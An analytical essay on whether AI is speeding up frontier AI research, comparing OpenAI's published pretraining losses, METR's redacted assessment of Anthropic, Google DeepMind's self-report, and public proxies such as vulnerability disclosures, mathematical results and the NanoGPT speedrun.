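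In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%, so a loss of 1.00 would fall to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. The decline is smooth because extra compute makes many predictions slightly better, and the loss averages over all of them. Benchmark scores can jump because a model usually has to get every step of a task right. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 12% to 36%.

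Loss also avoids the shortage of hard tasks that affects METR's time horizon. No model predicts text perfectly, so there is always some room to improve, although part of any text is unpredictable. Developers can keep their test text unpublished, which makes it less likely that a model has already seen it.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers' many techniques mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, since a computer can store text in fewer bits if it can guess most of what comes next. Pachocki therefore wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress and use it to inform common safety standards. OpenAI hesitated to publish its figures because they show competitors where it stands, but decided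 that shared safety measures were more urgent.

The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability reaches about 50%. This forecast is hard to test in advance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

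Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten times, according to METR's estimate as reported in a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The faster fall is more surprising if loss follows a power law, because loss should then fall by slightly less each year when effective compute grows at a constant percentage rate.

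However, progress before the break was uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022 and March 2023. The fitted line shows about the same fall for the whole period up to the break. Mowshowitz points out that loss then differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better than both. The new pace is seven times the average of the old period but only about twice the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Since GPT-4, loss has fallen to 0.76, an average of only about 0.04 a year. The sevenfold figure therefore depends heavily on the years when OpenAI's loss barely changed.

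Several things could have caused the break. OpenAI may have used much more training compute, or its researchers may have found better methods, with or without help from agents. It may also have trained its newer models on more code, which would help them predict a test set of code. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, because that plot would separate the first explanation from the others.

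The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small set is less of a problem for comparing models than for interpreting a single score, because all 13 models predict the same text. If the text is unusually difficult, it is difficult for all of them, and the differences between them remain informative.

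### Two years of research released at once?

The forum user gw offers a more ordinary explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all those improvements together and use the extra chips in a few increasingly large runs. Spud, the model that OpenAI's president credited to two years of research, appeared close to the break in METR's chart. gw estimates that the base model behind GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, long enough for another large pretraining run.

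A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI could have produced the whole fall in loss from stored-up progress, without any increase in the pace of research. In the opening example, a developer's effective compute normally grows 9× a year, or 81× in two years. Under the 2020 power law, an 81-fold increase cuts the loss by 20%, which would take it from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.73, lower than the 0.76 OpenAI reached. The exact figure means little, because the power law came from much smaller models and from web text instead of code.

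gw doesn't insist that this account is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and considers it a mistake that METR's report left it out. The criticism seems fair. The account uses events that people already knew about, and it explains both the flat years and the timing of the break. It doesn't exclude a contribution from AI, since agents may have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems.

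If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as the stored-up improvements and idle chips run out, but if research itself has sped up, the fast decline should continue. METR left out of its fit an unreleased internal model on OpenAI's chart that has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the catch-up had not clearly ended by November. OpenAI thinks a great many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which would be hard to explain with research from 2024.

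OpenAI could settle much of this sooner with its own records. If it dated each improvement by when a researcher first showed that it worked on small models, anyone could see whether most came from before 2026. It could then test how much the older ones contributed.

Patel and Han (2026) show how such a test might work in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data had cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

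OpenAI could do the same with its private methods. It would train one set of models with everything it knew at the end of 2025 and another with everything it knows now, using equal amounts of compute. If the two sets had almost the same loss, the break would have come from stored-up research and extra chips. A large difference would show that OpenAI had made unusually fast progress during 2026. A test on small models would miss some of the gains, though, because much model research consists of making very large runs possible.

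On 4 December, Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR then added to its analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This supports gw's view that the earlier stagnation exaggerates OpenAI's break. But if Anthropic's smaller acceleration is real, OpenAI's stored-up research can't explain it. Something that affected both companies, such as AI agents or a larger supply of chips, may have contributed.

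### What loss leaves out

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The main objection is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's account of Kaplan's article, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability, including on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but left loss almost unchanged.

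OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 illustrate this. They had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives slightly different scores, which show the same disagreement between loss and capability for other pairs of OpenAI models.

| Earlier and later model | Change in loss | Change in ECI |
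|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Little difference | 125.8 to 152.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | Roughly none | 128.3 to 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Worse | 137.2 to 152.0 |

Anyone tracking only OpenAI's loss would have reported stagnation in 2024 and 2025, just as the capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast. A loss test requires a model to predict each token of a fixed text straight away, so a reasoning model can't work through a problem before answering.

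In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress is not reflected in their pretraining loss. Ivanov measured the loss of the base versions of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then used a regression to predict each model's ECI score from that loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores were 6.9 points higher for each later year of release. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%) would have continued with no change in loss.

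Ivanov warns that this share may not apply to the closed models of frontier developers. It probably also varies over time. At OpenAI it seems to have been close to 100% between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and smaller since then.

The measures disagreed again in 2026, in the opposite direction. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a break then. On 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note described by Techkoll. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Models can write at length on the benchmarks behind both indexes, so both abilities raise their scores. OpenAI's models may have relied on the two in different proportions over time.

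Suppose a developer's index score rises 16 points a year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from better pretraining and 14 from better use of long answers. In 2026, the developer moves people and chips back to pretraining, and the split becomes 10 and 6. Its pretraining loss falls much faster in 2026, but its models improve at the same overall pace.

METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. It can explain why there was no break at all only if the gains from long answers slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That timing is plausible if OpenAI moved resources from one to the other, but would otherwise be a coincidence. The indexes may also lag, since they score finished models from several developers.

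### Why two companies' curves don't share a scale

Loss depends on both the model and the test text. Code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so a model usually has a lower loss on code than on a novel. OpenAI and Anthropic measured their losses on different datasets, so a loss of 0.80 at one company and 0.90 at the other wouldn't show which had the better model. Even the slopes are hard to compare, because the same improvement in a model may reduce the loss more on one kind of text than on another.

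Two companies that used the same text could get different results if they split it into tokens differently. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and a model's loss on it is 0.90, so the losses on the individual tokens add up to 900. A new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides the same text into 900 longer tokens. A model that predicts the whole text equally well then has a loss of 900 / 900 = 1.00. That increase would cancel more than four years of progress at OpenAI's old pace.

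OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If they don't, the chart could be missing some progress after GPT-4, although a change in 2024 can't have caused a break in 2026. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting the losses so that they don't depend on the tokenizer. A developer can do this by dividing the total loss on a text by the number of characters in it.

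The choice of training data is harder to correct for. A developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. For this reason, Patel and Han compared their small models on benchmarks instead of by loss on one fixed text. OpenAI's test set could also be biased if AI agents wrote some of the code in it, because newer models may predict that code well after learning from similar AI-written code. However, Ivanov measured loss separately on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. That makes a bias towards code less worrying, though Ivanov's tests didn't use any company's private codebase.

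A developer that wanted to mislead outsiders could raise or lower its loss. To look more advanced, it could train on text that closely resembles the test set. If developers agreed on a limit, it would instead want its models to look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z, yet it could be extremely capable.

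Testing on many kinds of text would make both tricks harder. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) covers 546 separate domains, because a single loss on mixed text can hide large differences between them. With such a test, a suspicious improvement in only a few domains would stand out. An outside evaluator could also choose new text for each test and keep it secret until afterwards.

Within one company, loss on the same text with the same tokenizer can measure pretraining progress better than any capabilities index. If a new model reaches a loss of 0.80 with a third of the training compute that an earlier method needed, the developer has found improvements with a combined compute multiplier of 3× in pretraining. Repeating the comparison every few months would show how quickly the developer finds such improvements, which is the measure of research output that growth accounting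 requires. The comparison requires each model's loss and training compute, but OpenAI's chart gives only the loss.

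## How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and is AI the cause?

OpenAI's loss chart leaves out training compute, but METR has seen records of both pretraining and training compute at Anthropic. After eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but only part of the evidence, so outsiders can partly check the size of the speed-up but can hardly check its cause.

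### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. The team saw data on headcount and on how staff used AI. According to a METR list quoted by Mowshowitz, it also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

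METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions.

Anthropic alone decided what non-public information could appear. METR states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its findings, but it couldn't describe what had been removed.

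Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, because other developers could copy some of what a detailed explanation of the speedup described. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives evaluators in its position a reason to soften their criticism.

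METR began a planned check of how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. That decision fits poorly with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track.

### How much faster?

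Most of METR's team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that can be graded. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

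The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimates differ in what they allow for.

| Estimate | Factor | Range | What the range leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR | It is not a formal interval, and readers can't see much of its basis |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | The choice of models and the assumed scale of difficulty |
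| AECI, other analysis choices | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 | Error in each model's score |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 | None reported | |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it is weaker evidence against a small speed-up than it looks. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, which determines how much improvement a point near the top of the scale represents compared with one lower down. The factor of 1.9 becomes 1.1 if a new point represents 58% as much improvement as an old one, and 2.9 if it represents 153% as much. According to Brinsa, most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so benchmark scores alone can't show which is right. The judgement that the true factor is about 2 must therefore depend partly on the redacted evidence.

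METR gives two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' inflated scores would then make the benchmarks look easier than they are and understate Anthropic's recent gains. The 1.4 is more accurate in the first case and the 1.9 in the second.

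Epoch AI's public index offers a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scores 149.9, a rise of about 14 points a year. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 in October 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 somewhere above that. Even if Opus 5.5 scored only 166, the rise since Opus 4.5 would be about 17.6 points a year, or 1.25 times the earlier pace. Opus 5.5 would have to score about 174 to match a factor of 1.9. This check supports some acceleration at Anthropic, though it uses release dates and includes no unreleased models.

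### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic keeps some of its best models internal, so its releases are a poor guide to its progress. METR had the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated factor was 1.9 with the newer internal models, compared with about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card for a Haiku model. The estimate in an earlier system card, for Opus 5.5, was at least 1.5.

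The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the errors. The internal models had more effect on the shape of the trend, making a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's old pace was 13.6 AECI points a year, so a year at 1.9 times that pace adds 25.8 points. The table shows four ways to divide that gain between a jump and a faster pace. The second row uses the slope from dprkay's refit of Anthropic's scores, and the third uses the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend line.

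| Explanation | Points from the jump | Lasting pace, relative to the old one | Points expected in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pace only | 0 | 1.9 | 25.8 |
| Small jump and faster pace | 3.7 | 1.63 | 22.2 |
| Jump the size of Mythos Preview's gap | 5.8 | 1.47 | 20.0 |
| Jump only | 12.2 | 1 | 13.6 |

A jump alone can't easily explain the year's progress, because it would have to be about twice as large as the one people noticed. But a jump combined with a smaller increase in pace explains it as well as a doubling of pace does, and Epoch AI found the same combination when reasoning models arrived. With a standard error of two points per model, it would take about 13 months to distinguish the second row from the first, and about eight to distinguish the third from the first. Until then, an estimate of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 for the lasting pace seems more defensible than a flat 2,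 at least from AECI alone.

AECI may also miss some of the progress that matters most for research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic decided not to release. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress. But on Anthropic's test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 some general skills because it was meant for internal work. If so, AECI would understate its ability. However, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the substitution test, higher than Mythos 5, so that test doesn't follow general capability closely either.

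### Explanations other than AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes the most obvious alternative to AI as the cause, because a company can always get a better model by training it with more chips. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this finding also counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, though not against a bottleneck that would appear only at several times today's pace.

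Hiring is harder to dismiss, because one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. But if Anthropic had 1.5 times as many researchers as its normal growth would have given it, the acceleration factor would be only 1.1 under the square-root rule from the opening example. To double the pace of progress by hiring alone, the company would need nine times as many researchers as normal, and more if they duplicated each other's work. Hiring can therefore explain part of a speed-up of 1.4, but little of a doubling.

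METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. These could include better organisation and a larger investment in reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist suspects OpenAI had made a year earlier. Davidson notes that the details are redacted, so readers can't tell whether these changes gave Anthropic a one-time boost or are still speeding it up.

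Anthropic's old pace may also have been unusually slow. METR lists the company's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 among the reasons the true acceleration could be lower. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose by 16.6 points a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If a point on the two indexes is worth about the same, Anthropic's new pace of 25.8 points a year is only 1.6 times as fast as the whole industry's pace in that period. Some of the company's speed-up would then be catching up, which is usually easier than finding an improvement first.

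Tuning to benchmarks could create a false acceleration only if it increased after October 2025. METR's reading of the 1.4, which is one of two, suggests that Anthropic may do less of this tuning than others. METR also warns that the models solve more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks almost completely. Scores can then understate how much new models differ in ability, which would hide some progress.

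### Did more experiment compute help?

The finding about training compute leaves out the chips that researchers use to try ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that these deserve much of the credit. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they have three times as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute. Tadepalli uses a production function in which the pace of software progress is proportional to:

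labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same extra factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect and compute for 45%. The 80% that METR attributes to AI then splits into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra compute.

The share depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added beyond its normal growth. As in the opening example, the table assumes that multipliers must arrive three times as fast to double overall progress, and that causes unrelated to AI account for a fifth of that increase. The shares are calculated with logarithms because the inputs multiply.

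| Experiment compute, relative to normal growth | Uplift needed | AI's share | Extra compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 80% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 63% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 52% | 28% |
| 2.4 | 2.4 | 44% | 36% |

Anthropic's accounts make the last row look too extreme. If research still took 60% of the company's compute in the first nine months of 2026, its annualized spending on research compute was 3.7 times the 2025 level. If research compute normally triples every year, it would have grown 2.6-fold anyway in the ten and a half months between the midpoints of the two periods, so the extra factor was about 1.4. An extra factor of 2.4 would have required practically all of Anthropic's compute, leaving almost none for customers.

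This check is rough. If research compute normally doubles each year instead of tripling, the extra factor is about 2. Anthropic could also have moved chips from training runs to experiments, which wouldn't appear in its accounts. But rented compute got more expensive in the third quarter, so the number of chips grew less than spending. Tadepalli is probably right that an AI share of 80% attributes too little to experiment compute, though a share of 50% to 65% fits the accounts better than one below 50%.

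The two figures also measure different things. The smaller share corresponds to the slowdown Anthropic would have seen if its researchers had lost AI in October 2026 but kept the chips. If AI had never helped them, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, and the loss would be closer to the full 80%. Tadepalli's figure is more useful to a regulator, who could limit experiment compute without restricting the models, and Tadepalli argues that it supports such limits.

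### Where the 80% comes from

METR calls the 80% a subjective guess with substantial uncertainty. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, an 80% share means that AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and that without AI the pace would have risen to 1.2 times the old one. If the pace rose to only 1.3 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to 1.24 times. If the pace tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.6 times.

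The guess applies to the pace in October 2026 rather than to the whole year. A reorganisation in late 2025 would normally produce a single gain, so if Anthropic's models were still improving unusually fast a year later, something else must have sustained the pace. AI tools are an obvious candidate because they improve with every model. But if much of the year's gain was a one-time jump, there is less continuing acceleration to explain, and the late-2025 causes could account for more of the total.

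METR's own argument could be stronger than this one, but Cotra writes that its reasons for believing AI is the main cause are redacted. The unredacted evidence is mostly testimony. One researcher said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that they now try far more of them. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up research, but it doesn't show how many of the extra experiments led to better models. Anthropic's staff also had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

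AI also still worked mainly as an assistant. METR reports that models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw "signs of life". AI can have a large effect without this autonomy, since fast coding and experiment design can speed up research while people make the main decisions.

Staff gave much larger figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. The average in October was about 12 times. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. People can see how colleagues have voted, keen users are probably more likely to answer, and an emoji doesn't show whether "faster" means the same tasks in less time or more valuable research. In May, METR (2026) had already judged a far more careful Anthropic survey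 to be weak evidence.

The acceleration would be just as important if AI did not cause it. Davidson points out that if progress did speed up and AI was not responsible, either other inputs grew faster or each unit of research effort produced more progress than people had thought. In the second case, future automation would be more powerful, because each hour of AI labour would produce more progress.

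### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident about this than before. According to Benzinga (2026), one reason was that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer captured further gains.

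Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, which calculated 1.97 from one indicator, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's suggestion seems right. The public sentence accurately described the central estimate, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. A reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, so the dispute was about the early warning rather than immediate danger.

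By early November, Anthropic's share-offering document said the company might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy's condition about the cause is easy to meet. It requires only a plausible case that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling, and even Tadepalli's 44% is substantial.

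The pace is less certain. If METR's interval for AECI is treated as a rough guide to probability, there is about a 40% chance that the factor is above 2. That estimate doesn't account for the scale of difficulty and the possible jump, which mostly suggest a lower factor, or the redacted evidence, which apparently suggests a higher one. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. If models are improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade, the overall factor could be below 2 even if METR's central estimate is right.

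However, the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the following twelve months, although it was not confident. If Anthropic is at about 1.9 times and expects to accelerate, it would struggle to explain why it doesn't expect to reach 2 times. On the public evidence, it is unclear whether the observed pace has doubled, but Anthropic has probably met the threshold as written.

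How Anthropic applies the threshold may matter more than the exact figure. The August report lists a change to the threshold for automated research among its recent policy revisions. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer to change a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act on an obvious danger that falls just short of it. If so, outsiders could infer less about what Anthropic will do after a model crosses the threshold than the policy implies.

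### Why does Google DeepMind report no speed-up?

A month before METR published its assessment, Google DeepMind reported a very different result for its own research. According to Decrypt, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

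The shared public index suggests the companies differ somewhat. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon reached 166 the following October, a rise of 12 points in eleven months. Over the same period Anthropic's best public score rose by at least 16 points, so its models improved at least a third faster. But Anthropic began four points behind, so part of its faster rise may again have been catching up.

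Google's other figures are weak evidence about uplift. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, but that share doesn't show how much work AI saved. A steady index also doesn't rule out a modest acceleration. If Google's index is as noisy as the earlier example assumed, an acceleration by a factor of 1.3 would take about a year to stand out clearly from the old trend. Google may also have a different standard for "significant", since its safety framework refers only to a substantial speed-up from historical rates and gives no number.

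Google attributed its above-trend score to compute and organisation, while METR ruled out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic and attributed most of the remaining acceleration there to AI. Google assessed itself, and it is difficult to know whether METR would have reached the same conclusion from Google's records.

In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report. AI could contribute a large part of Google's progress without increasing the pace if it only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The company also has different incentives in the two settings, because attributing a speed-up to AI makes a good impression in an interview but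 could trigger the company's own safety rules in a risk report.

The remaining possibility is that Google's pace changed after October. If so, its later Gemini 4 models should score above the old trend line on its internal index, and the gap should keep growing without a matching increase in compute.

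## What can outsiders track without a developer's help?

Anyone without the access METR had at Anthropic has to rely on proxies, public quantities that should change when AI speeds up research. Company accounts and capability indexes are the best known, but accounts mostly reflect sales, and an index can't show why the pace of progress changed. Outsiders can also count discoveries, follow open research contests, run their own tests on the models, and watch how developers hire, buy chips and release products.

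### Discoveries in software, mathematics and algorithms

If AI speeds up research in general, discoveries should come faster in fields where anyone can count them. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026) looked for this in software vulnerabilities, mathematics and algorithms, using January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might first become visible. It found a different result in each field.

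Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers could exploit, showed the sharpest rise.

| Software | Disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026 | Linked to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 27, of which 18 confirmed |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

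Mantell and Stewart also report a spike in disclosures after Claude Mythos came out. Disclosures that credit AI account for little of the rise at Microsoft, although people may use AI without saying so. The extra flaws may also matter less than the earlier ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew only 10%. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so that gap may narrow.

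In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. Mathematicians solved 13 problems from Ben Green's list of 100 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026 they had solved three more, counting one half-solved problem, and two of the three solutions used AI. At the old rate, there would be about a one in nine chance of solving three or more in that time, so the list alone is weak evidence of acceleration. An AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale listed in 1998, adds to the case, though a single result is better evidence of what AI can do than of how often it can do it.

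METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithmic progress. The series include the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013, and contests to train small models quickly. This result matters most here because a better algorithm is the closest public equivalent of a compute multiplier.

METR suggests several reasons for the difference, including spending. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A developer can therefore raise the number of vulnerabilities found by paying for more searches, even if its models haven't improved. Outsiders see fewer algorithmic improvements than developers make, because publishing a compute multiplier helps a developer's rivals. Developers also choose which gains to announce, and these can sound larger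 than they are. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important calculation by 23%, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

Counting research papers is even less informative. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 70,000 papers from a large preprint server. The number of AI papers posted there each year had more than quadrupled, but in most other fields growth had hardly changed. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Established authors appeared on more papers, mostly because teams had grown. Frontier developers also keep much of their best work out of such papers, so the count could rise while their own research slowed.

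### The NanoGPT speedrun

A contest avoids some of these problems because everyone works on the same task with the same hardware. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a set loss on eight H100 chips as quickly as they can. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

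Most of the speedup came from shallow and moderate changes, such as switching to a new software library or adjusting a setting. Together these made training about 21 times as fast, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. Contestants also relied heavily on existing work. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones.

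AI agents shared the credit with people for four records, none of which METR considered deep. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. Recent human records look similar, so METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people. Outsiders can't tell from the contest how many attempts failed, how much compute the agents used or how closely people guided them. By August, the number of AI-credited records had risen only to five. But records had become more regular from September 2025, and some contestants may have used AI without crediting it.

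The speedrun contest can produce methods that are useful for large models. One early record introduced the Muon optimizer, a way of adjusting a model's weights during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. But the contest model has only 124 million parameters, while frontier models probably have hundreds of billions or more. According to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, new algorithms tend to save more compute in larger models. A contest on a small model therefore misses many of the most valuable ideas, and it rewards some tricks that would fail in larger models. It also covers only pretraining. These limits make the speedrun a poor measure of how fast a frontier developer is improving its models, though it is a fair sample of quick experiments on training code.

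Researchers can also run agents on the contest themselves and measure the cost. METR (2026) proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more per dollar than an agent. When METR ran this test in July, the horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were noise. The best models reached up to about $3,000. Each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour, so an agent with a $3,000 horizon has matched people only for about the first 1.2%. METR measured agents working alone, so the result doesn't show how much they would help a human contestant.

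Newer models did much better on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. Each started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8% for the older GPT-5.5. These are each model's best results, and scores vary a lot between runs.

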